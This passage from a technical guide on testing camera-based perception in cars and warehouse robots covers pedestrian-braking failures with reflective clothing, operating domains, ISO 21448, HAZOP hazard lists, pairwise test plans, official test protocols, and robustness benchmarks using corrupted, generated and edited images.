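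All six cars avoided an adult dummy in a shop-bought safety vest. Nearly all of them detected the dummy far too late or not at all when it wore the standardised workwear of construction workers, police and rescue crews. Every car had detected a child dummy in dark clothing, but nearly all failed the test with a child dummy that had reflective clothing and a school bag.

The Mercedes was the only car that detected the child with reflectors, who ran out from behind a parked car. According to Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*, it still had trouble with the workwear, warning too late or braking only partially, and couldn't fully prevent the collision.

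The test is very sensitive because at the reference speeds a car is at the limit of what it can manage, so even a small delay in braking leads to a collision. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. A failure could therefore mean anything from braking slightly late to not detecting the person at all, and ADAC's press release doesn't give the speeds, light levels or number of runs needed to distinguish between them.

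Choosing the highest successful speed can also mislead, because a car that avoided a collision at its limit partly by luck may well fail a repeat run, even if the clothing is unchanged. All six cars succeeded with the plain vest, so luck is unlikely to explain why nearly all of them failed with the workwear. The child scenario has no such control, and it changed two things at once, since the school bag alters the child's outline as well as adding reflectors.

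The results also can't be used to rank the cars, because each had its own reference speed. ADAC spokesman Fabian Faehrmann cautioned in dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung* that results can't be transferred from one car to another. But he thought other cars with the same systems would probably have similar problems, especially models from the same manufacturing group.

### What might cause the failures

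ADAC suspects that the fault lies less in the hardware than in how the software classifies road users, and expects that an update could fix many cars. It points out that the Mercedes detected the child, which shows that the Mercedes has good enough sensors, but not that the other five cars do. Stronger evidence is that the same car avoided the dummy in dark clothing at the same speed. The strips add light to the scene and are unlikely to hide a person from radar, so the sensors probably received enough information to detect them.

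Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* reports that the six cars included both camera-only systems and systems that combine camera and radar, so one type of sensor can't easily explain the results. It adds that ADAC didn't establish a cause for any individual car. Kidd and Spivey didn't establish one either, but suggested that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection software is too brittle. None of the testers inspected the software or recorded its detector's output. Four more specific explanations are possible, and several may be true at once.

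The reflective strips probably saturate in the image, but this alone shouldn't matter much, because a strip contains little detail that identifies a person. The strips are probably also too small to make auto exposure darken the rest of the image. At 20 metres, the strips on one person might cover 0.04% of a frame with a 60-by-45-degree view, which would raise the average pixel value by only about 0.1 even if every strip pixel were at 255. The CX-5's results also suggest that saturation isn't the whole explanation. On the unlit road, the car slowed more for a large reflective jacket than for plain black clothing, but didn't slow at all for narrow strips. Scattering in the lens could still surround each strip with a halo that covers the edge of an arm or leg.

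**A broken outline** may explain the results. Limb strips divide a person into separate bright pieces, while a reflective jacket produces one solid shape. This explanation fits the CX-5's results well, and it fits the finding by Burgert and colleagues that standard classifiers depend heavily on outlines. It can hold even if the body is visible. With 20 lux on the crossing, the CX-5 detected the black outfit well enough to slow by 84%, and the black fabric between the strips was just as well lit in the trials with strips. If the outline was still in the image, the much stronger edges of the strips must have outweighed it. The CR-V's results fit less well because the solid jacket also reduced its braking at 20 lux, from 39% to 0%.

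Kidd explains in IIHS's release that strips on the joints and limbs also let human drivers quickly recognise the movement of a person. A detector that processes one frame at a time can't use that movement, and a tracker can't supply it unless the detector first produces a box to track.

ADAC's experts suspect, according to dpa-AFX, that reflective strips close to the ground confuse the systems. Roads are full of low reflectors on marker posts, cones, barriers and bicycle pedals, and a car that braked hard for all of them would be dangerous. A classifier may therefore mistake a trouser strip for one of these objects, or software that runs after the classifier may filter it out. This would explain why a vest caused no trouble in ADAC's test while full workwear and a small child did. Full workwear also has more strips than a vest, and they are on the limbs, so the test can't show whether the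 cause is the strips' height, their number or the way they break up the body's outline. However, AAA's safety outfit included reflective trousers, and the Camry and the Model 3 avoided it in every night run.

People in full reflective workwear are probably rare in the night-time driving images used for training, so a network has had little chance to learn that this pattern of bars means "person". This would explain why the Accord performed well by day, when the same clothes look like a brightly coloured person with grey tape, and why results differ between manufacturers, who train on different images. But the test reports give no information about the training data, and it is hard to think of a track-test result that would rule this explanation out.

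The last three explanations fit together. If the training images contained few people in reflective strips, the network may never have learned to recognise a person whose outline the strips break up, and it would still associate low reflectors more with road furniture than with people. A classification fault of this kind seems the most likely cause in at least some of the cars. The Malibu's early warnings and late braking suggest that in others the fault may lie between detection and the decision to brake.

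An engineer with access to the detector could test much of this easily. Moving the same strips from the ankles to the chest would show whether height matters, and covering every second strip would show whether the number of strips does. If the detector labels a box "traffic cone" when the strips are low, that shows that this car's detector can mistake them for a cone.

### Why people should keep wearing it

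ADAC advises pedestrians, especially children, to keep wearing reflective clothing in the dark. It considers the benefit of being visible to drivers much larger than the risk of an emergency brake reacting too late. Its release contains no calculation, but figures from the ADAC Foundation in Familienportal NRW's *Good visibility through the dark season* support the advice. A driver can see a person in dark clothing from 25 metres, in light clothing from 40 metres and in reflective clothing from 140 metres. A car at 50 km/h needs about 40 metres to stop, including the driver's reaction time. At that speed, the driver sees a person in dark clothing too late to stop, but sees one in reflective clothing about ten seconds before reaching them.

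Emergency braking, by contrast, matters only when the driver fails to react, and its benefit on dark roads is already so small that reflective clothing can't reduce it much. In earlier IIHS research, pedestrian emergency braking reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had a negligible effect on dark roads. ADAC notes that neither the law nor the Euro NCAP protocols require a car to pass a test with reflective clothing, so drivers can't assume that a highly rated car will stop for a road worker.

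### What changes on a mobile robot

These tests all used cars, and the effect could be weaker or stronger for warehouse, construction or delivery robots. Robots usually move much more slowly than cars, so the detector gets more frames and the robot has more time to brake. The reflective strips look grey under ceiling lamps, so a robot without its own lamp may never have this problem indoors.

Reflective strips may cause more trouble for a robot with a lamp beside its lens than for a car. If the lamp is 5 centimetres from the lens, the angle between them as seen from a strip three metres away is about 1 degree, the same as for the car at 40 metres. The strip is then about 1,600 times as bright as black fabric, at a distance where the robot may already need to slow down. The strip may also return enough light from a depth camera's infrared projector to saturate the sensor and spoil the distance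 reading where the person is.

Training data could also cause the opposite error. Most people in photographs from a building site wear orange or yellow, so a network trained on those photographs may depend on the colour. It would do well in a test with site workers but might miss a visitor in a dark coat, or report a vest on a coat hook as a person. A test therefore needs people with and without high-visibility clothing, under both the ceiling lights and the robot's own lamp.

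The garments also vary. Autotouring reports that European motoring clubs tested 25 safety vests and found that 13 didn't comply with the standard EN 17353, which allows colours such as pink as well as yellow-green and orange-red. A classifier that recognises one new yellow vest may still fail to recognise a worn orange one that has lost half its reflective coating.

ADAC's reasoning about drivers doesn't apply to a driverless robot, because nobody is there to notice the strips when the software fails. But people often drive forklifts in the same aisles, and removing the strips to suit the robot would make workers harder for those drivers to see.

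## Deciding which conditions to test

The requirement "it must work on our site" is too broad to test in full. Even a small warehouse has far more combinations of light, surfaces, clothing and lens dirt than anyone has time to try, so the tester has to choose some. The choice matters because a test can't reveal a failure in a condition it doesn't include.

### Stating the operating domain

The list of conditions to test starts from the operating domain, the stated range of conditions that the robot has to handle. For cars, this is usually called the operational design domain. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines it as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". A note adds that "designed" means "specified" here, so the domain is a specification rather than a finding about what the system can do. It includes the system's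 own state, such as its speed and the abilities of its sensors.

A useful statement gives numbers and places. For a warehouse it might read: aisles 1 to 12 and the west loading dock, 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. all year, 50 to 100,000 lux, dry or wet concrete, glass office doors on aisle 3, people in any clothing including full reflective workwear, a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, and a lens that staff clean once a day. The tester can infer from "west" and "all year" that low sun will shine into the dock on some evenings. Walking the site with a light meter at several times of day helps, because people who visit only at noon tend to overlook the light at sunset.

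The tester then goes through everything that varies within the domain and asks how it could produce each of the three kinds of error.

| What varies | Miss | Wrong class | Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, such as low sun through the dock door | Glare hides a person in the doorway | A crouching person in silhouette looks like a box | The lens produces a ghost image |
| Surfaces, such as glass, a wet floor or polished steel | The detector outputs nothing for a glass door | A steel trolley looks like the shelving it reflects | The wet floor shows an upside-down person |
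| People, such as workers in reflective strips | The strips break up the outline | Strips near the ground look like a traffic cone | A vest on a hook looks like a person |
| Camera, such as dust or a smear on the lens | The veil of scattered light lowers contrast | Blur merges a person with the cart they are pushing | The smear looks like an object that never moves |

Some of these entries are based on measurements and others are guesses. Guesses are acceptable at this stage because a wrong one wastes only a few test runs.

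### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers systems that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken. It calls the weakness behind such behaviour a functional insufficiency, which can lie in the specification or in the technology. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that activates the weakness and contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, a car on a highway brakes because its emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The weakness is the perception software's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever features of the sign and road led to the mistake.

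In the dock, the weakness might be that the detector depends too much on outlines. The triggering condition is a person wearing reflective strips, lit by the robot's lamp. The detector outputs no box around the person, which the standard calls an output insufficiency, and the robot drives on, which is the hazardous behaviour.

Separating the condition from the weakness is useful because a tester can often identify the condition without knowing the weakness. AAA's tests made it fairly clear that something about the safety outfit at night stopped the Honda Accord from braking, though nobody has found out why. Under the standard, a condition is only a *potential* triggering condition until a test shows that it can set off the bad behaviour. For a new robot, that applies to nearly everything in the table above.

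According to two notes in the standard, a trigger can consist of several conditions that build up gradually, and foreseeable misuse, including use outside the operating domain, also counts as a potential trigger. If staff are likely to send the robot across the yard occasionally, the yard belongs on the list even though it is outside the domain.

The standard formally covers only series-production road vehicles, excluding mopeds, so a warehouse robot can't comply with it, but its vocabulary works just as well for robots. It also separates the evaluation of known scenarios from that of unknown ones. A list of test conditions, however good, covers only the known scenarios.

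### The SET framework, step by step

Williams proposed the SET (Self, Environment and Target) framework to trace a perception failure back to its sources.

**The state tree** lists everything that could affect perception, under three branches. Self is the robot, including its camera and any shiny bodywork that reflects light into the lens. Target is whatever the robot needs to perceive, and Environment is everything else. Each item in the tree has variables that describe its state. At the dock, these include the camera's exposure time and how dusty it is, the sun's height and direction, whether the floor is wet, and the person's clothing and distance.

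**The factor tree** shows how those sources impair perception. The sources are its leaves, the perception task is its root, and between them are factors such as glare or motion blur. Low sun, a dusty lens, a wet floor and a forklift's headlamp all contribute to glare, which lowers the chance of detecting the person. Testers can use the tree to identify which conditions may act through the same mechanism and which combinations may add up.

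**The perceptual factor model** quantifies this by predicting the probability of detection, as described earlier for glare warnings. Its inputs can be the states of the sources or the strength of the factors. Williams suggests using a neural network or another probabilistic model. He hopes it will produce statements such as "detection probability drops to 90% in heavy rain", which an engineer can put into a safety case and a site manager can understand.

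Suppose a model built from early runs predicts 97% detection for a dark coat at five metres under ceiling lamps and 71% for the same coat in low sun. The tester would then do most of the remaining runs in low sun near the dock door. The framework could save effort this way, although the model's predictions are least reliable for combinations of conditions that nobody has tried.

Williams's paper is a short proposal with no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that teams who use the trees find more failures than teams who don't. The trees organise what a team already knows, so the wet floor will be missing from the tree if nobody on the team thinks of it.

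### CV-HAZOP's list of visual hazards

A HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) uses prompts to help people think of conditions they might otherwise forget. Chemical engineers have long used it on industrial plants. They list the parameters of each part of the plant and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For example, combining "more" with the pressure in a pipe leads them to ask what happens if the pressure is too high.

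Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues did this for computer vision in general in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). They divided the path from light source to software output into seven locations: the light sources, the medium (such as air or fog), the single object, several objects together, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. They then paired the 52 parameters of these locations with 17 guide words, some of which they had added to cover space and time, giving 884 combinations. Several people went through each combination separately and then compared notes. Some combinations meant nothing and others had several meanings, so the final list has 947 entries. The team reports that the work took nine experts a year and that anyone may use the list for free.

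Here are four of the entries, slightly reworded:

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Overexposed objects |
| Object, reflectance | As well as | The surface is both shiny and dull | Highlights distort recognition |
| Several objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is closer than expected | The system takes a mirrored scene for real |
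| Camera optics, aperture | Where else | Reflections in the lens project the aperture's outline | The system takes the outline for an object |

A free list from 2015 already included phantom people in mirrors and ghost images of the sun, so a robot team can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen these problems.

Most entries won't apply to a given robot. As a trial, six experts filtered the list for stereo vision, which calculates distance from two camera views. They found 289 entries relevant and 552 irrelevant, and they couldn't decide on the other 106 from the test images alone. They looked for the 289 hazards in three popular test datasets. KITTI, a set of street scenes, contained 76 of them, or 26%. The two indoor datasets contained 57 and 34. Many effects of multiple light sources, of the medium and of the sensor were missing from all three, so a good score on these datasets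 wouldn't show whether a system can handle them.

Zendel and colleagues also tested whether the hazards increase errors. They outlined the affected areas and ran six stereo programs on all three datasets. For every program and dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was higher than in the whole image, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. Randomly placed boxes of similar size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the small size of the areas doesn't explain the difference. The KITTI results are less reliable because that dataset lacks reference distances for more than half of its pixels, and the experiment tested distance measurement rather than classification.

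This is decent evidence that the listed hazards are real, but not that the list is complete. Zendel's dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (2023), puts the total at over 1,000 entries, so the list has grown since. Percentages of hazards covered can also mislead, because they give a rare lens effect the same weight as low sun at a busy door. Most entries describe a single deviation, while many of the failures that worry robot testers require two or three at once.

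### From 720 combinations to 20 runs

Suppose the analysis for the warehouse leaves five factors:

- light: ceiling lamps, dim night lighting, midday daylight, low sun or a flashing beacon
- surface next to the person: matte floor, wet floor, glass door or steel trolley
- clothing: dark, white, reflective vest or full reflective workwear
- camera: clean lens, dusty lens, or clean lens with the robot's lamp on
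- distance: 2, 5 or 10 metres

Testing every combination of conditions takes 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 720 set-ups. At 15 minutes each, that is 180 hours, not counting repeat runs.

Pairwise coverage, a method from software testing, needs far fewer runs. It pairs every level of each factor with every level of every other factor in at least one run. There are 143 such pairs here, and each run covers ten. The plan needs at least 20 runs because the two factors with the most levels form 5 × 4 = 20 pairs, and each run can cover only one of them. Here, 20 runs are also enough. Each cell below is one run.

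| | Matte floor | Wet floor | Glass door | Steel trolley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ceiling lamps** | dark, clean, 2 m | vest, lamp, 5 m | white, clean, 5 m | workwear, dusty, 10 m |
| **Night lighting** | vest, dusty, 5 m | dark, lamp, 10 m | workwear, lamp, 2 m | white, clean, 10 m |
| **Midday daylight** | white, lamp, 10 m | workwear, clean, 5 m | dark, dusty, 2 m | vest, dusty, 2 m |
| **Low sun** | workwear, clean, 5 m | white, dusty, 2 m | vest, clean, 10 m | dark, lamp, 5 m |
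| **Flashing beacon** | dark, lamp, 10 m | white, clean, 5 m | workwear, dusty, 2 m | vest, lamp, 2 m |

If the detector always misses people in full workwear when the robot's lamp is on, the run with night lighting and a glass door will expose the problem. The runs will also reveal any other failure that needs only one or two of the listed conditions, provided it happens every time. If a failure happens in only 30% of attempts, a single attempt has a 70% chance of missing it, so each run needs to be repeated.

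The tester also can't tell from a failed run which pair of factors was responsible, because each run contains ten pairs. The tester has to repeat the run, changing one factor at a time. If the robot finds the person when only the lamp is switched off, and also when only the workwear is swapped for a dark coat, then the lamp and the workwear are both involved in the failure.

The plan does not guarantee that every combination of three conditions is tested. For example, the table includes low sun on a wet floor (with white clothing), low sun with a reflective vest (next to a glass door) and a reflective vest on a wet floor (under ceiling lamps), but no test combines low sun, a wet floor and a vest.

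A failure could require all three conditions. Suppose the robot faces the sun. On a dry floor, the detector can make out the person's legs. On a wet floor, the sun's reflection hides the legs, but a dark coat still stands out against the bright doorway. If the person wears a bright vest instead, it blends into the doorway, and neither half of the body has a visible outline. The robot could pass all 20 runs and still miss this person every time.

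Light, surface and clothing form 80 triples, of which the plan covers 20. Covering every triple of all five factors would take at least 80 runs. A sensible compromise is to run the 20 and then add any triples for which the team can name a mechanism that could mislead the classifier. The factor tree helps to find these, because low sun, dust and a wet floor all lead to the same node. If some combinations are impossible on the site, the tester has to rearrange the plan, which sometimes adds a run or two.

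Pairwise testing covers only the factors and levels that the testers listed. If they left out mirrors, they won't find a failure that happens in front of one, whether they do 20 runs or 720.

### What the official tests prescribe

The US and European tests of pedestrian braking, the obvious official tests to copy, both leave out most of the conditions that mislead robots' object classifiers.

NHTSA adopted the US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, on 9 May 2024 and made some corrections that November (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, applies to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The car must warn the driver and then brake without touching the pedestrian dummy.

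Euro NCAP is a consumer rating that manufacturers join voluntarily (ETSC, *Euro NCAP*, 2026). Its new scheme began in January 2026. The table draws on the July 2026 edition of Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) and on Palao, Schram and colleagues' *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, which explains how the scheme deals with conditions that are hard to create on a track.

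| Condition | US standard | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 2,000 lux or more | Over 2,000 lux, even, without strong shadows |
| Night | 0.2 lux or less, with low beams and separately with high beams | Pedestrian tests with street lights and low beams; manufacturers' data for some other scenarios at 1 lux |
| Low sun | No tests towards or away from a sun below 15° and within 25° of the car's direction | No tests towards or away from direct sun; manufacturers' data instead |
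| Wet road or rain | No tests | No tests; manufacturers' data on rain |
| Shiny surroundings | Not among the test conditions | No highly reflective surfaces in view |
| Reflective clothing | Not among the test conditions | Manufacturers' data on the target's "appearance" |

These exclusions are reasonable, because a test that decides whether a car may go on sale has to give the same result in Michigan in March and Arizona in August, and testers can't control the sun. But they remove conditions under which cameras struggle. On a road that points at the sun, the US exclusion covers at least the first and last hour of daylight, since the sun takes about an hour to climb 15 degrees near the equator and longer elsewhere. A test is still valid with the sun straight ahead at 16 degrees, where a camera with a 45-degree vertical view has the sun in its frame.

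The US standard limits its general requirement in the same way. The braking system must work "under the conditions specified in S6", the section with the exclusions, so on a plain reading the rule doesn't require a car driving into low sun to brake for a pedestrian. The car must also tell the driver when a blocked sensor degrades the system. The wording doesn't make clear whether glare counts as blocking a sensor, which is unfortunate given what NHTSA has found in its investigation of Tesla.

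Euro NCAP gives some credit for harder conditions. For frontal collisions, about 80% of the points come from a standard range of tests, 10% from an extended range with higher speeds or a smaller overlap between the car and the target, and 10% from what it calls robustness layers. Some layers vary how the target moves, and laboratories check these on the track. Others vary what the sensors perceive, including sun glare, bad weather and the target's appearance. Palao and colleagues explain that Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturer's data for these. Braking may get somewhat worse but must remain available.

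Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes 26 frontal-collision set-ups for the layers that laboratories can check. They include bollards, bins, parked bicycles, the headlamps of an oncoming car at night, and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. None of the set-ups includes low sun or a change of clothing.

ADAC's claim that neither the law nor Euro NCAP requires a car to pass a test with reflective clothing therefore needs only a small correction about Euro NCAP. An early draft of Euro NCAP's scheme names reflective clothing as an example of a changed appearance, and research for the scheme included runs with a dummy in a high-visibility jacket. But the scheme leaves the subject to manufacturers' own data, within a tenth of the score, and a car can lose that tenth and still rate well. By the law, ADAC presumably means the European approval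 rules, such as UN Regulation 152. The US standard's test conditions don't mention clothing either, and they leave the dummy's specification to a separate regulation.

None of these documents applies to a warehouse robot. The closest equivalents are ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, and the IEC 61496 series, for devices that detect people near machinery, which includes parts on camera-based devices. A tester should treat the requirements in the current editions as a minimum. The standards weren't written for a particular site, so the tester should also cover local conditions such as the west-facing dock and the glass doors on aisle 3.

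### Passing the list and failing next to it

Euro NCAP changed its scheme because some systems did well in its fixed tests but badly in slightly different ones. Palao and colleagues report that some cars with high scores in a simple crossing scenario braked far less once the testers put traffic cones along the road, parked a car at the side or hid part of the pedestrian. A small change in the target's angle sometimes made a disproportionate difference. The paper doesn't establish whether the detector, the planner or something else was at fault. A robot developer would need to know this to fix the problem, though Palao and colleagues argue that it matters little to someone buying a car.

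A robot can pass every test and still be close to failing, partly because its detector applies a threshold. Suppose the detector needs a score of 0.5 to report a person, and it gives a person 0.55 in every condition on the list. If a streak of dust or a slightly lower sun reduces that score by 0.06, the detector misses the person. A second robot that scores 0.9 throughout has the same perfect record. Only the scores distinguish the two robots, which is a good reason to record them as well as the passes.

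Developers can also tune their software to the listed test conditions, often without meaning to. If they know that the dummy wears a black jacket and stands five metres away, they will collect images of black jackets at five metres and adjust the software until it works. Palao and colleagues acknowledge this danger for cars. Their old scenario in which the car ahead brakes had just four test cases. The new version has eleven speed combinations and seven points of impact, and for the layers that involve movement, a random draw decides which one the laboratory applies. The US standard instead allows any value within a range, such as any speed from 10 to 80 km/h towards a stopped car.

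Instead of always placing the person at five metres, testers can pick a random distance between four and seven, and someone outside the development team can keep a few set-ups secret until the end. Random draws within a range don't test conditions outside it, so those need separate runs. If the operating domain ends at 50 lux, a few runs at 30 lux will show whether performance declines gradually or collapses below the limit. Conditions that nobody thought of need another approach, such as an automated search through altered or simulated images.

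If the robot fails in low sun and nobody can fix the problem in time, the team can shrink the operating domain, for example by keeping the robot out of the west dock for the last two hours before sunset. This works only if something enforces the restriction, such as a timed no-go zone on the robot's map, and if the robot is still worth using in the smaller domain.

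## Tests with altered photographs and simulated scenes

A physical test needs a person, a robot and perhaps a quarter of an hour per set-up. In that time, a computer can run an object detector on thousands of altered or simulated images. Testers can therefore try combinations that a 20-run plan leaves out, and measure how far a condition can change before the detector fails. The results are reliable only to the extent that the images match what the robot's camera would have recorded.

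| Method | What the tester starts with | What the tester gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard corruptions | Labelled photographs | Error rates at a few fixed severities |
| Generative editing | Photographs or class names, and a description of the change | Error rates as one condition changes |
| Metamorphic tests | Unlabelled photographs | How often the output changes when it shouldn't |
| Rendered scenes | 3D models of objects, surfaces and lights | Error rates for chosen sun angles, materials and clothing |

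### Standard corruptions and the ImageNet-C formula

A corruption is a fixed method of degrading a photograph after it is taken, such as adding noise. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard test that applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to test photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects, including changes in brightness and contrast.

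Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of a reference classifier, the older network AlexNet. For corruption $c$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at severity $s$. ResNet-50 scored 57% for brightness, so it made a little over half as many errors as AlexNet. It scored 80% for one kind of noise and averaged 77% over all 15 corruptions.

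A low corruption error may just mean that the classifier is better on all photographs. On undamaged ones, ResNet-50 got 23.9% wrong and AlexNet 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. Its 57% for brightness therefore reflects little more than its general advantage, and under noise it loses a good part of that advantage. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each classifier's error on undamaged photographs:

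$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{ref}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

On this measure, they found almost no progress between AlexNet and the ResNet family.

Adding up the errors across severity levels also hides where they occur. Suppose one detector misses 2, 3, 5, 10 and 30% of people at five levels of darkening, and another misses 10% at every level. Both sums are 50, so both detectors get the same corruption error. On a site that never reaches the darkest level, the first detector is safer. A robot tester should therefore keep the five figures separate and count missed people instead of errors over all classes.

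### Whether corruption scores carry over to real conditions

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They calculated how much better each one did on corrupted images than its accuracy on standard photographs would predict. They then checked whether classifiers with this advantage also did better than predicted on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs of the same classes. The correlation was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. ImageNetV2 doesn't isolate lighting, so this weak correlation doesn't settle whether tests with corrupted images can predict failures at dusk or in glare.

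In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made a comparison closer to a robot's situation. They tested networks that had all been trained on the same set of street images to assign a class to every pixel. The table shows how closely the networks' scores on artificially corrupted images agreed with their scores on real photographs taken in bad conditions.

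| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Night, fog, rain and snow together | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that corruptions are a reliable substitute on average, but acknowledge that the brightness corruption represents real night poorly. One likely reason is that ImageNet-C's published code for this corruption makes pictures brighter, so the result resembles overexposure more than darkness. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern on the same real photographs in nearly the same words, so it is probably not independent evidence.

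A high correlation between scores on corrupted and real images would show that networks that do better on one tend to do better on the other. It wouldn't give a tester the miss rate at a particular site, because real night could still cause three times as many errors as the artificial version. Corruption scores are therefore more useful for choosing between detectors than for deciding whether one is safe.

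*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to natural changes much better than others. For a warehouse robot, it makes sense to keep noise, motion blur and loss of contrast, which dim light and glare cause, and to drop the corruption that stretches the picture like rubber.

A newer problem is that many vision networks now learn from huge collections of web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found noisy, blurred and foggy pictures in one such collection, so a high ImageNet-C score may only show that a network has seen similar damage in training. A robot benefits if its detector has seen plenty of noise, but the score then gives little information about conditions that are rare on the web, such as a worker in reflective strips lit by a robot's own lamp.

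Li and colleagues designed six deliberately strange distortions to avoid this problem. One lightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid over the picture, somewhat like patches of sun and shade on a floor. The best classifiers now match or beat the best of the 19 people who took the same test. This is encouraging for large models in general, but the people saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds, and a robot's onboard computer may be too small to run such a model.

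### Changing one condition gradually

Real conditions don't come in five fixed steps. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, built a kind of slider for image generators. For each object class and each change, such as "in heavy snow", they trained a small set of extra weights for the image generator Stable Diffusion. They then add these weights to the generator's own in an adjustable amount:

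$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{change}}$$

At $s = 0$, the generator produces an ordinary picture of the object, and raising $s$ adds more snow. The extra weights act only in the last 75% of the generation steps, after the generator has laid out the picture, so the object mostly keeps its shape.

The tester runs the classifier on the pictures in order and notes the failure point, the smallest $s$ at which it gives the wrong class. If a classifier recognises a dog at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not at 1.5, the failure point for that dog is 1.5. The failure points of many pictures show whether errors build up slowly or occur all at once. Among the more than 40 classifiers that Dünkel and colleagues tested, failures typically built up slowly in snow, but many occurred suddenly at about 1.5 when the pictures turned into cartoons.

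The ranking of the classifiers could also change with the severity of the alteration. Of the network types in that test, a standard vision transformer (a common type of network) coped best with a mild painting style and worst with a strong one. A tester who tried only one severity could have picked the wrong network.

The 14 changes in CNS-Bench are eight artistic styles and six kinds of bad weather, so its results don't cover lighting. To cover it, someone would have to train and check a "low sun" slider, which could go wrong in several ways.

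The generator may remove the object altogether, and the classifier is then marked wrong for not finding a dog in a picture that no longer shows one. Dünkel and colleagues filter out such pictures with four automatic similarity checks, discarding a picture if it fails two of them. In a hand-labelled sample, the filter caught 88% of the bad pictures and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter caught 90% but discarded 36% of the good ones. The wrongly discarded pictures tend to be the difficult ones, so a filter that discards many of them makes the classifier look better than it is.

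Generated pictures may also be too easy. Dünkel and colleagues trained a classifier on real photographs and tested it on pictures of real and generated weather. Its accuracy on the generated pictures stayed near 95% up to $s = 1.5$ and then fell, but remained higher than on the real photographs. They suspect that the real photographs contained other difficulties, such as noise and poor image quality, but unrealistically mild fog in the generated pictures would also produce this difference.

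Finally, the generator can change more than the tester asked for, a general problem that Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge. If photographs of low sun in its training data often showed people in winter coats, a "low sun" slider may add coats. A classifier that fails on the resulting images may be failing because of the coats rather than the low sun.

### Predicting a robot's failures from edited photographs

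Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to predict how often a robot arm would fail in new conditions without running it in them. Their method is called RoboART and needs only photographs from normal operation and access to the arm's control network:

1. An image-editing model changes one thing in each photograph, for example the colour of the light. It makes four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all.
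2. The control network converts each edited image into a long list of numbers, its internal description of the scene. The software measures how far this list is from the most similar lists for normal images.
3. It flags an image as anomalous if that distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the share of normal images flagged equals the robot's normal failure rate.
4. The predicted success rate is one minus the share of edited images flagged.

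For example, if a robot succeeds in 65% of normal attempts, the threshold is set so that the software flags 35% of normal images. If the software then flags 80% of the images with blue light, the predicted success rate in blue light is 20%.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on a real robot arm, using two control networks and 12 changed conditions. The conditions were three colours of light, three colours of table, four distracting objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height. They report how well the predicted order of the conditions matched the real one, and how much the predicted success rates differed from the real ones.

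| | Network combined with a path planner | Network alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in order (1 is perfect) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error in success rate | 10 points | 19 points |

The 19-point error probably includes real prediction errors, because with about 20 trials per condition, chance alone would produce an average error of at most about 9 points. The researchers consider 19 points roughly the noise expected from that many trials, which seems generous. The 10-point result is about as good as a test of this size can show.

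The predictions were still useful, partly because the real results were hard to guess. For the network with the planner, raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would do much more harm. The team then recorded about an hour of extra training data in each of the three conditions where RoboART predicted the worst performance (blue light, a blue table and the changed height). Success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold, and also rose with light and table colours that the extra data didn't include.

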